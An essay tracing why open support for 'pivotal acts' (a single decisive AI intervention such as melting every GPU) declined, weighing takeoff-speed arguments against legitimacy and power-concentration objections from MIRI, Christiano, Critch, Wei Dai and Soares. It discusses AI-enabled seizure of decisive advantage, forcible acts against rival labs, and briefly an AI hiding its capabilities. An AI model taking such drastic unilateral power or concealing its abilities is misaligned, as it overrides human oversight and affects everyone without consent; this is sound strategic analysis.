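# Why support for pivotal acts declined: takeoff speed or legitimacy?

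## What a pivotal act is and how its decline could be explained

A pivotal act is a single decisive intervention, usually made with advanced AI, that ends the danger of somebody else building an AI that destroys the world. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. His usual example is an AI that burns every GPU, the kind of chip that large AI systems run on. MIRI included such an act in an eight-step plan in 2017, and part of the small field of AI safety treated the idea as a serious strategy. Open support has fallen since about 2020. One explanation, takeoff speed, is that people came to expect AI to improve gradually, so they saw either no need or no opportunity for a single dramatic act. The other, legitimacy, is that people came to think that no private group has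 the right to impose such an act on everyone else, or that merely planning one does harm.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. The case for a pivotal act starts from the worry that many groups will learn to build AGI before more than a few learn to align it. If a careful laboratory builds a safe AGI and does nothing in particular with it, the world is still at risk, because a careless laboratory can build an unsafe one six months later. MIRI calls the time in which someone could destroy the world this way the acute risk period.

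### A guarded term and its looser uses

Yudkowsky's definition is broader than the GPU example suggests. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which he contributed, applies the term to "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He called this a guarded definition, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch but should not. He had in mind a researcher with a grant for AI safety who writes about robotic trucks and unemployment, then argues that unemployment slows growth, which worsens relations between countries, which makes an arms race harder to prevent. Each link may be real, but the paper is only one small influence among many and leaves the danger from AI unchanged.

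A pivotal act has to change the situation itself. Yudkowsky pictured a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic, and cards are dealt until an ace turns up. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that improved even odds of a red ace by one percentage point would be well worth having, but it would not count. His example is an AI of limited scope that scans fifty human researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would have about 27 years to work on alignment for every day that passed outside. They might still fail, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world.

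Arbital's list of candidates also includes making some humans much more intelligent than anyone alive and preventing any hostile superintelligence from arising. It excludes curing cancer and making a billion dollars. A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies counts as borderline.

Until November 2021, the entry used "pivotal" for any event with such enormous effects, including the destruction of the world. This made questions like "What is the easiest pivotal act?" ambiguous, because the answer depends on whether wiping out humanity counts. With Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor then limited the word to good outcomes, as most people already did.

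People still used the term inconsistently. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, complained that people were applying it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A delay qualifies only if it lasts as long as needed, or if a second plan turns the extra years into a lasting solution. Other people used the term more narrowly, for acts involving force. The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch attacked this version in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), describing acquaintances who wanted an aligned AGI team to shut down all other AGI projects "forcibly (even if nonviolently)". Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, found that many people took the term to mean using AGI to take over the world.

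If the forcible meaning of the term crowded out the wider one, some of the lost support may reflect that change in meaning. A group that disabled every rival laboratory would immediately face the objection that it had no mandate, but that objection would be weak against a group that raised human intelligence, since it would coerce nobody, or almost nobody. The term's history also complicates the idea of a simple decline after 2020. Raemon dated the Arbital entry to 2015, first heard the term in discussion in 2020, and saw it spread quickly once MIRI published a series of debates in 2021. Talk of pivotal acts was therefore growing when support is supposed to have begun to fall.

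### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated its speed with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors improving many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected AI systems to help build better AI systems, and thought takeoff could last between a few hours and a few years (Scott Alexander, 2022, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*).

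The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this picture a simple formula in his book *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the book, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows is optimization power, the effort going into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. While humans do the research, optimization power grows slowly. Once the AI does most of it, optimization power rises with the AI's own intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, it grows even faster. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

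In *Takeoff speeds* (February 2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano changed the terms of the argument when he measured takeoff by world economic output. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. So even a slow takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval, and a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could easily be moderate by Bostrom's.

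He argued that somebody will build a worse AGI first, because a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse AGI would affect the world almost as much. The best counterargument he knew of was the comparison of humans with chimpanzees, where a modest biological change produced a species that could conquer the planet. He thought the comparison was weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will select their AI systems for usefulness at every stage.

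Yudkowsky answered that smooth progress on an underlying measure can still look abrupt to everyone living through it. Regulators may keep moderately capable AI out of the economy until much stronger AI exists, and an AI with bad intentions may hide what it can do. Either would keep the four-year doubling from appearing in the statistics. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also disputes the use of economic output as a measure of takeoff speed. AI Impacts, a research group that has examined the historical record of such doublings, notes that the criteria for a takeoff are generally ambiguous, so two people who both say they expect a fast takeoff may not expect the same thing.

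A pivotal act depends less on the number of doublings than on what the rest of the world already has when the first AGI arrives. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano imagined AGI arriving in a world where "everything is already going crazy". He described his opponents as imagining a world much like 2018, in which one group is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in power to impose its will on all others.

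### The rival explanations

Alexander explained how takeoff speed affects strategy. In a fast takeoff, there is little warning, and whoever has the first AI controls the whole process and can act without lobbying any government. In a slow takeoff, there is time to test weaker systems and involve governments, but the outcome depends on competition among many parties, with "no real locus of control to do the affecting".

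Slow takeoff could explain the decline in two ways. It may have made a pivotal act unnecessary, because governments, companies and researchers would see the danger coming and respond in ordinary ways. Or it may have made one infeasible, because no single project would ever be far enough ahead to carry it out. People who gave up the idea for the first reason should feel relieved, while those who gave it up for the second may still wish it were possible and think the world is in more danger without it.

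Neither follows from merely thinking that slow takeoff is more likely. Alexander reported that Christiano still gave fast takeoff a chance of about one in three. A one-in-three chance of facing the situation the act was designed for would be a good reason to keep a plan in reserve. Someone who accepts those odds but drops the idea altogether probably has a further reason.

The second family of explanations includes several objections. The legitimacy objection is that a private group has no right or mandate to impose such an act on everyone else. The power-concentration objection is that an AI able to stop every rival project could also let its owner rule afterwards. The institutional objection is that merely planning such an act damages hiring, trust, and relations with other laboratories and with governments. Critch's case in 2022 rested largely on this last objection. In *Pivotal outcomes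 and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposed reaching the same end through many acts by many people and institutions, which he called a pivotal process.

A third family of explanations concerns neither takeoff speed nor legitimacy. Alignment may have come to look too hard. A pivotal act needs an AI that is powerful enough to do something drastic and aligned well enough to do only that, so someone who loses hope of building such an AI has no pivotal act left to support. Governments may also have become more willing to act. Three of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) said the field had underestimated public opinion and policy for years. Most people in it regarded governance as a dead end and hoped to solve the technical problem themselves, until ChatGPT was released in November 2022. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*,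 writing as one of the people behind it, said that events since the survey had opened "various policy windows".

### Necessity, and why the causes interact

Supporters of pivotal acts rarely claimed to have a mandate. They relied on the necessity argument, that an otherwise illegitimate act is justified because nothing else would prevent catastrophe. This argument depends on four premises: without intervention, somebody will build an AGI that kills everyone; no milder or more consensual measure would stop this; the act would stop it; and the people carrying it out could do so without causing a comparable disaster themselves.

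Most of the disagreement is over the second premise. In the discussion under Raemon's post, a defender argued that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without some major deliberate action. A critic replied that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding layers of defence and acting on a large part of the causal chain, not by a single heroic intervention. The critic expected most AI safety to come the same way, helped by developers' commercial interest in systems that do what they are told. The defender thought this too general to be useful, since a rule of thumb about complex systems does not help people recognise a real exception when it arrives. Raemon took a middle position, arguing that many small plans might add up to an exit from the acute risk period, but that many vague plans do not.

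Expected takeoff speed can affect how much weight people give to legitimacy. A passenger has no authority to drive a bus, but may seize the wheel if the driver faints at speed. If the bus is moving at walking pace and a relief driver is sitting in the front row, necessity no longer excuses the passenger's lack of authority. A slow takeoff similarly offers alternatives to a pivotal act, so an objection about mandates that people would have dismissed in 2015 can become decisive without anyone changing their moral views.

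The fall in support therefore does not divide neatly into a share for each cause. The figures below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Invented support for pivotal acts | Fast takeoff expected | Slow takeoff expected |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy objections not accepted | 80% | 40% |
| Legitimacy objections accepted | 30% | 10% |

Suppose support for pivotal acts falls from 80% to 10%. If people first come to expect a slow takeoff, that expectation might lower support to 40%, and objections about legitimacy would then lower it to 10%. Takeoff would account for 40 points of the decline and legitimacy for 30. But if the objections came first and lowered support to 30%, takeoff would account for only the remaining 20 points. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them would credit takeoff with 30 points, but the average is a bookkeeping convention and doesn't show why anyone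 changed their mind.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 70 stopped supporting pivotal acts. If none of them needed both reasons to do so, then 20 stopped because of takeoff speed alone, 30 because of legitimacy alone, and 20 would have stopped for either reason. If the expectation of fast takeoff returned but the legitimacy objections remained, support would rise only from 10% to 30%. The other 50 people, including the 20 who had both reasons, would still object to the legitimacy of pivotal acts.

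The table also shows the effect of the weakened necessity argument, but in the share of supporters lost rather than in points. Under fast takeoff, the objections persuade 50 of 80 supporters, or 62.5%. Under slow takeoff, they persuade 30 of 40, or 75%. The objections are more persuasive when alternatives exist, but the drop in points is smaller because there are fewer supporters to persuade.

In a different invented world, everyone might hold the legitimacy objection only if alternatives existed. The objection would then not reduce support under fast takeoff, and support would return to the full 80% if people expected fast takeoff again.

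### Five tests

The simplest way to tell these explanations apart is by timing. Christiano published his argument in February 2018, Critch published his objections in April 2022, and ChatGPT appeared that November. A fall in support soon after 2018 would suggest that takeoff speed was the cause, while one that began only in 2022 would suggest a different cause. The test is imprecise because people can hold an objection for years before someone writes it down, and because three of the possible causes were operating at the same time by the end of 2022.

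A second test is to assume that takeoff will be fast and see which objections remain. The objection that no project will have a large enough lead no longer applies. The objection that no company has a mandate to disable its rivals still does, as does the worry that planning to disable them makes them race harder. This test shows which objections depend on takeoff speed, but it cannot show which ones persuaded readers.

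People who have changed their minds provide evidence that is closer to an experiment. If someone changes their view of takeoff speed but not their political views, and their support for pivotal acts changes too, that support probably depended on their view of takeoff. The same reasoning applies if only their political views change. Few people fit either case, and the evidence comes from their own accounts of their reasons.

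If takeoff speed explains the decline, people who expect a fast takeoff should still favour pivotal acts. McLean's interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, give a first hint that they don't. Four experts thought a hard takeoff (a jump to superintelligence within months, days or even hours) was likely, and one thought it unlikely. Yet when McLean asked how the field might prevent a catastrophe, the main answers were technical solutions (eight people), regulation (seven), spreading a culture of safety among developers (six) and basic science (four). The answer closest to a pivotal act was one person's suggestion that the first five or so AGIs, if aligned, might stop a sixth from seizing power. But the sample is small and includes nobody from MIRI, where supporters were most likely to be found.

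The last test is whether support returns once people expect fast takeoff again. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns of changes "on a timescale far shorter than what human institutions are designed for", which is close to the old premise. If expecting slow takeoff was the main cause of the decline, supporters should return as that expectation fades. A partial return would be harder to interpret, because in the invented table, reversing a cause that accounts for as many as 40 points of the fall restores only 20.

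### What evidence there is

No published survey appears to have measured support for pivotal acts. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Bensinger wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies, but asked only how large the risk was. Rethink Priorities came closest in October and November 2022, when it asked 229 people with knowledge of AI governance for their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI. It received 107 replies and shares the results only on request. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* (2025), about 30 readers of the forum LessWrong voted on options that ranged from never building AGI to subsidising it everywhere. A global pause did best, and a pivotal act was not among the options.

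The "80%" and "10%" in the invented table therefore don't correspond to any real figures, and the decline itself is an inference from what people wrote and stopped writing. One small sign of it is that AI Alignment Forum's *Pivotal Acts*, a page that collects posts on the subject, listed only three in June 2026, all at least three years old, though that may only mean that nobody has kept the page up to date. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* guessed that most people who thought a pivotal act necessary were already unwilling to say so in public. If so, the written record shows a fall in open support that was larger than the fall in belief.

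## MIRI's 2017 plan and the early objections to it

In December 2017, two months before Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*, MIRI described in an appeal for donations how humanity might survive the arrival of AGI. MIRI (2017) worked backward from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely lead there, until it reached something people could already do. The resulting chain has eight steps and does not include the terms "pivotal act" or "takeoff".

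### From a good future back to the first AGI

1. Humanity works out what kind of future would be best and brings it about. MIRI thought people could say very little about this yet, and that anyone who rushed to settle it would make catastrophic mistakes.
2. To avoid rushing, humanity needs a stable period in which to improve its judgement and solve the alignment problem in full.
3. Before that period can begin, somebody has to end the acute risk period, because people who may face extinction within a few decades will decide under pressure and decide badly.
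4. Ending the acute risk period takes some powerful new technology. MIRI believed there were several plausible candidates but named none.
5. The likeliest way to get the technology soon enough is for a project to have an AGI carry out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks.
6. For this the project needs a "minimal aligned AGI", meaning an aligned AGI with no more ability than the tasks demand, since every extra ability makes alignment harder.
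7. To build one, a well-run project needs a technological edge over its rivals, and its developers need to understand in detail how their system solves problems.
8. Developers will only understand their systems that well if leading researchers choose suitable designs from the start. MIRI expected most other designs to take years to align afterwards.

The pivotal act is the step in which the project uses its new technology to end the acute risk period. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggested an act that would destroy much less property than melting GPUs. Thousands of fast-running copies of the best thinkers, like the copied researchers in Yudkowsky's example, could watch AGI projects around the world and step in only where danger was close. But whoever ran the copies would have a worldwide surveillance system.

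MIRI called a project fit for the task "operationally adequate". Such a project would guard its secrets, keep its research to itself, have enough resources, put alignment first, and have "trustworthy command" and "a commitment to the common good". MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains the last two. Trustworthy command meant that everyone in charge understood how dangerous the work was, and that non-technical managers could not interfere if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abandon the project. A commitment to the common good included moral humility, meaning not rushing to carry out every idea that sounds good. These conditions concern the competence and character of the people inside the project, and give nobody outside it a vote, a veto or a right of inspection.

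Some readers thought the eight steps were MIRI's own programme. MIRI replied that they described what it would be "least surprised to see happen in the world, conditional on good outcomes". It was not trying to develop AGI, and its own work concerned the last step, helping other developers choose designs they could align. This was a more modest role than it had claimed a few years earlier in a publication which said that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or "a functional equivalent", creating a safe AI. The clarification answers the charge that MIRI meant to seize power for itself, but not the objection that no private group may impose a pivotal act on the world.

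Other readers took "minimal aligned" to mean "minimally aligned", as if MIRI were recommending that developers do only the minimum safety work. MIRI actually meant that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also keep its abilities to a minimum.

MIRI had promised to say more about its strategy. When a reader asked about the promise, the reply was that some of the topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it was comfortable publishing. So the most detailed official statement remained a few paragraphs on a fundraising page.

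### The premises, and which of them need speed

Four and a half years later, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. It fills in much of what the eight steps leave out. Together the two texts support an argument with seven premises.

| | Premise | Does it need a fast takeoff? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many groups will become able to build AGI. | No. Cheaper hardware and published algorithms are enough. |
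| 2 | An AGI that nobody has aligned would kill everyone, and aligning one is hard. | No. |
| 3 | Governments and companies will not agree to stop in time. | Not strictly, but a fast takeoff leaves them less time. |
| 4 | A careful project will reach AGI first, far enough ahead to stop everybody else. | Yes, unless its lead is many years long. |
| 5 | Nothing milder than a pivotal act would be enough. | No. |
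| 6 | The careful project can align its AGI well enough to carry out the act. | No. A fast takeoff makes this less likely. |
| 7 | The people in charge would carry out the act and then give up the power it gave them. | No. |

Only the premise about the careful project's lead comes close to requiring a fast takeoff. The rest of the case for needing a pivotal act is that alignment is hard and coordination fails, and both could be true even if AI improved gradually for twenty years. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argued that if all the powerful actors refrained together, they would only postpone the danger, because weaker actors would keep catching up unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

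He was most emphatic that no weak act would be enough. When people suggested using AI only for something safe, as they often did, he answered that a sponge is also safe, but building one does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. His example of a weak act was having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which might be useful but wouldn't prevent anybody from building an AGI.

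Yudkowsky also had a general reason to think the search for weak acts would fail. The act has to stop rivals who are about as capable as the people trying to stop them, and who will resist. If humans could do this with their present abilities, they wouldn't have to wait for AI. If they can't, they need a system that does things they couldn't work out themselves, and such a system is not harmless merely because it is weak. This is a good argument against expecting one weak AI to solve the problem with a single act. It applies less to many modest uses of AI that together change what governments and companies are willing to do. Yudkowsky ruled those out mainly because he did not expect persuasion to work.

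Yudkowsky used "burn all GPUs" as an example of a pivotal act, but he did not recommend it. Tiny machines would have to find every GPU on Earth in a very complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He believed that every known pivotal act lay outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can discuss respectably. So he picked one that slightly overstated the power required, which let him show how strong the AI must be while truthfully denying that he advocated the act. The drawback was that many people knew the idea of a pivotal act chiefly through an example he did not want carried out.

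Two of the premises are in tension, because alignment has to be hard enough that careless projects fail at it but easy enough that the careful one succeeds. By 2022 Yudkowsky thought it was too hard for anyone on the current path. He had also lowered his standard a long way, writing that he would accept a powerful AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought a team able to get that far could probably push the chance below 5% with slightly more effort. Accepting that risk makes sense if everyone would otherwise almost certainly die, but for anyone less certain of that, it is a gamble with a billion lives that a small group would take without asking.

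### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles at regular intervals, and that the leading project is a fixed number of months ahead of the next one. Its advantage is then

advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's system about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times (2^6) as capable.

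MIRI also wanted the leading project to spend much of its lead on safety. If a project with a six-month lead stops improving its system for five months while its rival carries on, the project has one month's lead left when it acts.

| Capability doubles every | Value of a six-month lead | Value left after five months of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.06 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.12 |
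| 3 months | 4 | 1.26 |
| 1 month | 64 | 2 |

If capability doubled every year, a careful project that used its lead as MIRI advised would have almost no advantage left to overpower anybody. Even if capability doubled every month, the project would be only twice as capable as its rivals. A much longer lead can make up for slow progress. With yearly doubling, a project needs a six-year lead to be 64 times as capable as its rivals. The two years that Yudkowsky allowed before others catch up would make it four times as capable.

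All of this rests on the strong assumption that the lead stays the same length in calendar time however fast progress becomes. Suppose instead that the rival's system is always about 70% as capable as the leader's, perhaps because the rival has about 70% of the resources. The leader's system is then always about 1.4 times as capable, and the lead shrinks as progress speeds up, from six months if capability doubles yearly to about two weeks if it doubles monthly. A fast takeoff would then give the leader no greater advantage and less time for safety work. Theft would be worse still, since a rival that copied the leader's system would eliminate the lead overnight. MIRI's insistence on secrecy makes sense for that reason. The lead could also grow on its own if the leader's AI did most of the research and better AI did it faster, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

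The numbers also don't measure how much capability a pivotal act takes, so a factor of 64 on an arbitrary scale might be far more than enough to disable every rival, or far too little. But the arithmetic does explain why people who came to expect gradual progress stopped believing that one project could act alone.

### Did MIRI predict a fast takeoff or only prepare for one?

In a 2026 online discussion of *AGI Ruin*, people who had followed MIRI for years disagreed about what it had predicted. One recalled explaining in 2018 or 2019 that he found it completely implausible that an AI would improve itself within days or months before the world had seen anything remotely comparable. MIRI's defenders now said they had never forecast this and had only declined to rule it out. He was unsure whether to believe them, but he knew he would have made bad predictions if he had relied on his reading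 of MIRI's work. Another participant pointed to Yudkowsky's 2008 paper *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In his reading, Yudkowsky was openly undecided about takeoff speed but insisted that any plan must cope with the fastest plausible case, an emphasis the participant found somewhat excessive.

The paper partly supports both of them. Yudkowsky wrote that he assumed large jumps in intelligence partly because this was the cautious assumption, and partly because he thought such jumps probable. *AGI Ruin* keeps the same emphasis. It opens with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and warns against assuming that people will have time to react. So Yudkowsky did expect rapid progress, but he also had a reason to prepare for it even if it was unlikely.

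Christiano gave a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance. That estimate undercuts a plan based on predicting a fast takeoff, but not a plan kept as insurance against one. If MIRI's readers thought the plan relied on that prediction while MIRI meant it partly as insurance, *Takeoff speeds* would have persuaded many of them to abandon the idea without refuting MIRI's own reasons for it.

### Objections from before 2018

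Objections to a small group holding so much power are older than the argument over takeoff. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has debated Yudkowsky for two decades, restated his in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He traces his opposition to 2004, when MIRI had another name and hoped to build a safe AI itself. The sentence he quotes from that year is mild advice about priorities and doesn't mention power or mandates. It suggests that the institute might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI and looking into ways to increase human intelligence.

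His charge of overconfidence can be dated more firmly, to *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* in 2013. Dai observed there that the plan needed complete and correct answers to a wide range of philosophical problems. People who have tried to solve such problems have a very poor record, and he asked what could justify a future team in thinking that it had done better. The 2025 version, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, likewise begins its list of objections with MIRI's decision to devise its own metaethics, a theory of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Dai once asked Yudkowsky directly how the rest of the team would catch his mistakes if he was its only philosopher.

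Secrecy made this worse. Dai compared the plan with cryptography, his own field, where researchers publish encryption methods with proofs that they are secure, and experts around the world have every incentive to find flaws. Even so, some of these methods have turned out years later to be insecure because the proof relied on a false assumption, for example about what an attacker could do. A small team working fast and in secret on a harder and less understood problem could not trust its own checking, however often it repeated it. Dai said he would feel better about a design that thousands of leading researchers had examined over years or decades, but MIRI's plan could not have allowed that. He thought it lucky that MIRI's ideas had fallen well short of working, because if they had almost worked, MIRI itself might have destroyed the world.

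Dai's last objection was to the idea that a careful project should build AGI first. One of his opponents argued that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody is going to anyway, it may be right for a careful group to do it before them. Dai did not accept even this, because people tend to think of themselves as good and careful and of others as evil or reckless. Every competitor can reason the same way, which leads to a race among groups that each believe they are the responsible one.

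The replies mostly accepted these points but denied that they were decisive. One defender agreed that governance, public distrust and extreme concentration of power were very serious concerns, but said that in a real emergency he would plausibly still tell the team to go ahead. Another argued that the problems were unavoidable, even for an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Such a laboratory would have a better claim to ethical procedure, but it would still have to improvise its philosophy and overlook hidden dangers, and some of its staff would still be able to seize power. If it waited for the whole world to agree, someone else would build AGI first. This repeats the necessity argument, which assumes that coordination will fail.

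Dai mainly criticized the idea of a "sovereign" AI that would shape the world permanently, and he acknowledged that an AI built for one limited task would need less philosophy. He stressed that nobody had found a good task for the later plan. If an AI burned every GPU, people would start making new ones the next day. Yudkowsky had a different act in mind but kept it secret, so outsiders could not examine the most important part of the plan. Dai suspected that the secret act had similar problems.

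The worry about power came up in September 2017 inside OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded in 2015. Musk wanted to be chief executive of a new for-profit company, with majority ownership and initial control. Two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that this structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship, and for the same reason they thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied within minutes that the discussions were over.

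OpenAI (2024) selected and published these emails while Musk was suing it, and the people who wrote them were negotiating for a share of control. The emails are therefore better evidence of what people in a leading laboratory were willing to say in 2017 than of their motives. They contain no objection to being first. In July 2017 Sutskever had listed "an overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things OpenAI needed. In a 2015 message reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman had written that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he therefore thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The founders accepted that coordination would fail and that someone should take the lead, but they objected to one man owning the result.

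None of these critics seems to have assumed a slow takeoff. In his July email, Sutskever expected hardware for AI to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a total increase of between 10,000 and 100,000 times. In as little as four years, he wrote, a single overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, there was a real chance of "waking up to AGI". He expected researchers to need another two to four years to find that algorithm. His forecast was mainly about when AGI would arrive, but an AGI that appears overnight in one company's data centre is close to the classic picture of a fast takeoff, and is also the situation in which a dictator has most to gain from owning the company.

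Dai's position required a long wait before AGI, which is different from a slow takeoff once AGI arrives. He had proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce more people of extraordinary ability, and delaying AI until they were old enough to work on the problem, which would take at least two decades. His objections to secrecy and overconfidence do not weaken if takeoff is fast, because a team with a few weeks to check its work is more likely to miss something than a team with ten years.

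The timing rules out the simplest version of the takeoff explanation. People in the field were worrying about a small team's overconfidence by 2013 and about unchecked power by September 2017 at the latest, so neither worry can have been a by-product of Christiano's essay. But on their own, the objections did little visible damage. MIRI published its eight steps ten weeks after the "dictatorship" email, on the same page as an appeal that raised about $2.5 million from 358 donors. Those donors were paying for research and may have had no opinion about pivotal acts, but the plan evidently did not put them off. Dai's explanation is that MIRI and its supporters argued against his objections in order to defend the plan, so the objections never became part of LessWrong's shared ideas. He thinks MIRI later abandoned its plan to build a safe AI mainly because of evidence that alignment was technically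 harder than it had hoped.

Other critics in those years questioned whether the plan could succeed. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (SI is the Singularity Institute, MIRI's former name) argued that developers who ignored safety would probably beat a team that insisted on proving its design safe. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) made a related point from MIRI's side, that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and other techniques, with an architecture quite unlike one built for safety. Both arguments undermine the premise that a careful project will have the lead, regardless of how fast AI improves after it reaches human level.

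### Soares's answer on power

MIRI's fullest reply on the question of power came from Nate Soares, its executive director at the time of the 2017 plan. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), written some months after Critch had attacked even the intention to carry out a pivotal act, Soares addressed an objection he often heard, that a small part of humanity shouldn't get so much control over everyone's fate.

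He agreed that it would be better if a competent worldwide collaboration managed the arrival of AGI, but argued that since none existed, the job fell to whoever was in a position to do it. He also agreed that no small group should decide what the long-run future looks like, and thought that no whole society should either. It would have been a tragedy, he argued, if the Romans had fixed their moral views in place permanently, and the same would be true of any society today. He concluded that the group should only end the acute risk period, then hand the larger decisions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. These are the second and third of MIRI's eight steps, which he now presented as an answer to a moral objection.

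The answer deals well with the fear that a few programmers will impose their values permanently, but less well with the objection about mandates. Everyone else would still have had no say in whether the act took place, what it destroyed, or when the group had finished, and Soares described no way for an outsider to make the group stop. He gave several reasons to expect the handover to go well. He argued that humanity could then study the problem without time pressure, and that researchers had already made progress on how to hand over power. He also thought that any group able to align an AGI would have shown unusual competence and sanity, which went together with a willingness to give power up, and that most people, on reflection, would not want to lock in their present morals. Some of these reasons require the public to trust the character of the people holding the power, and Dai's point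 about self-trust applies fully to them.

It is also unclear whether a single limited act is possible. *We should think about the pivotal act again* argues that somebody would have to suppress humanity indefinitely to keep people from rebuilding GPUs. Yudkowsky had described a version in which the machines also prevent anyone from connecting more than one new GPU to another, until somebody lifts the ban. That would solve the practical problem, but it would turn a brief intervention into a lasting prohibition, and whoever could lift it would hold a kind of power that no government has ever had. A government might also arrest the team and seize its AGI as soon as the first chips melted.

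Soares's case depends on his claim that a worldwide collaboration was out of reach, and commenters on his essay discussed how much time one would need. Rob Bensinger of MIRI expected perhaps a year, though he allowed it might be five, between the first AI that could match top scientists and the last time humans could match the best AI. He thought most hopes for governance depended on having something more like fifty years, with time for visible accidents, a scientific consensus, a political consensus and several rounds of correction.

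A critic replied that fifty years was too pessimistic. The main ideas behind nuclear deterrence dated from about 1960, and the superpowers signed their first agreement limiting nuclear arms in 1972. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968, and governments signed the treaty in 1972. New START, a later US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, took about two years. The critic concluded that two rivals could reach this kind of agreement in under five years once they wanted one.

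Takeoff speed does matter to the argument about legitimacy here. None of these treaties would have been ready within a one-year window. A slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would involve roughly four years of unmistakable economic upheaval, about as long as the ban on biological weapons took from proposal to signature. But that treaty had no verification system, and the Soviet Union broke it on a large scale. A ban on dangerous AI that failed in the same way would leave the world exposed to the project MIRI feared.

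## Andrew Critch's case against intending a pivotal act

Wei Dai and OpenAI's founders worried about what a few people might do once they had an AGI. In April 2022, Andrew Critch argued that a laboratory does harm in the years before that, merely by planning to stop its rivals by force. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* used a broad sense of force for such pivotal acts, which included hacking into competitors' computers to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running automated media campaigns to get them shut down by law, and demonstrating some frightening power and then bargaining.

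Critch had heard dozens of people argue for this. Some were joking, or half joking, when they said that a laboratory should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. When he pressed them, at least a dozen said they meant it. He met them among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and in the overlapping community of rationalists around LessWrong, but he didn't think they were a majority even there.

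### What the plan does to a laboratory and its neighbours

Critch argues that the problems for a project intending a pivotal act begin with hiring, because it needs people who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which then lose interest in working with them.

Critch also expected the hostility to spread inside the organisation. As the staff grows, colleagues know each other less well and some leave for other organisations, so it becomes less clear who "us" is in "us against the world". A new employee who questions the plan starts to look like a possible traitor. In June, Critch added that a chief executive who hires people willing to break into other companies for the greater good has to wonder whether one of them will walk out with a thumb drive and use the AGI against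 the company.

If the project does build something powerful, its staff will want to use it before competitors can defend themselves or shut the project down. Critch thought this pressure would lead to rash decisions that made extinction more likely.

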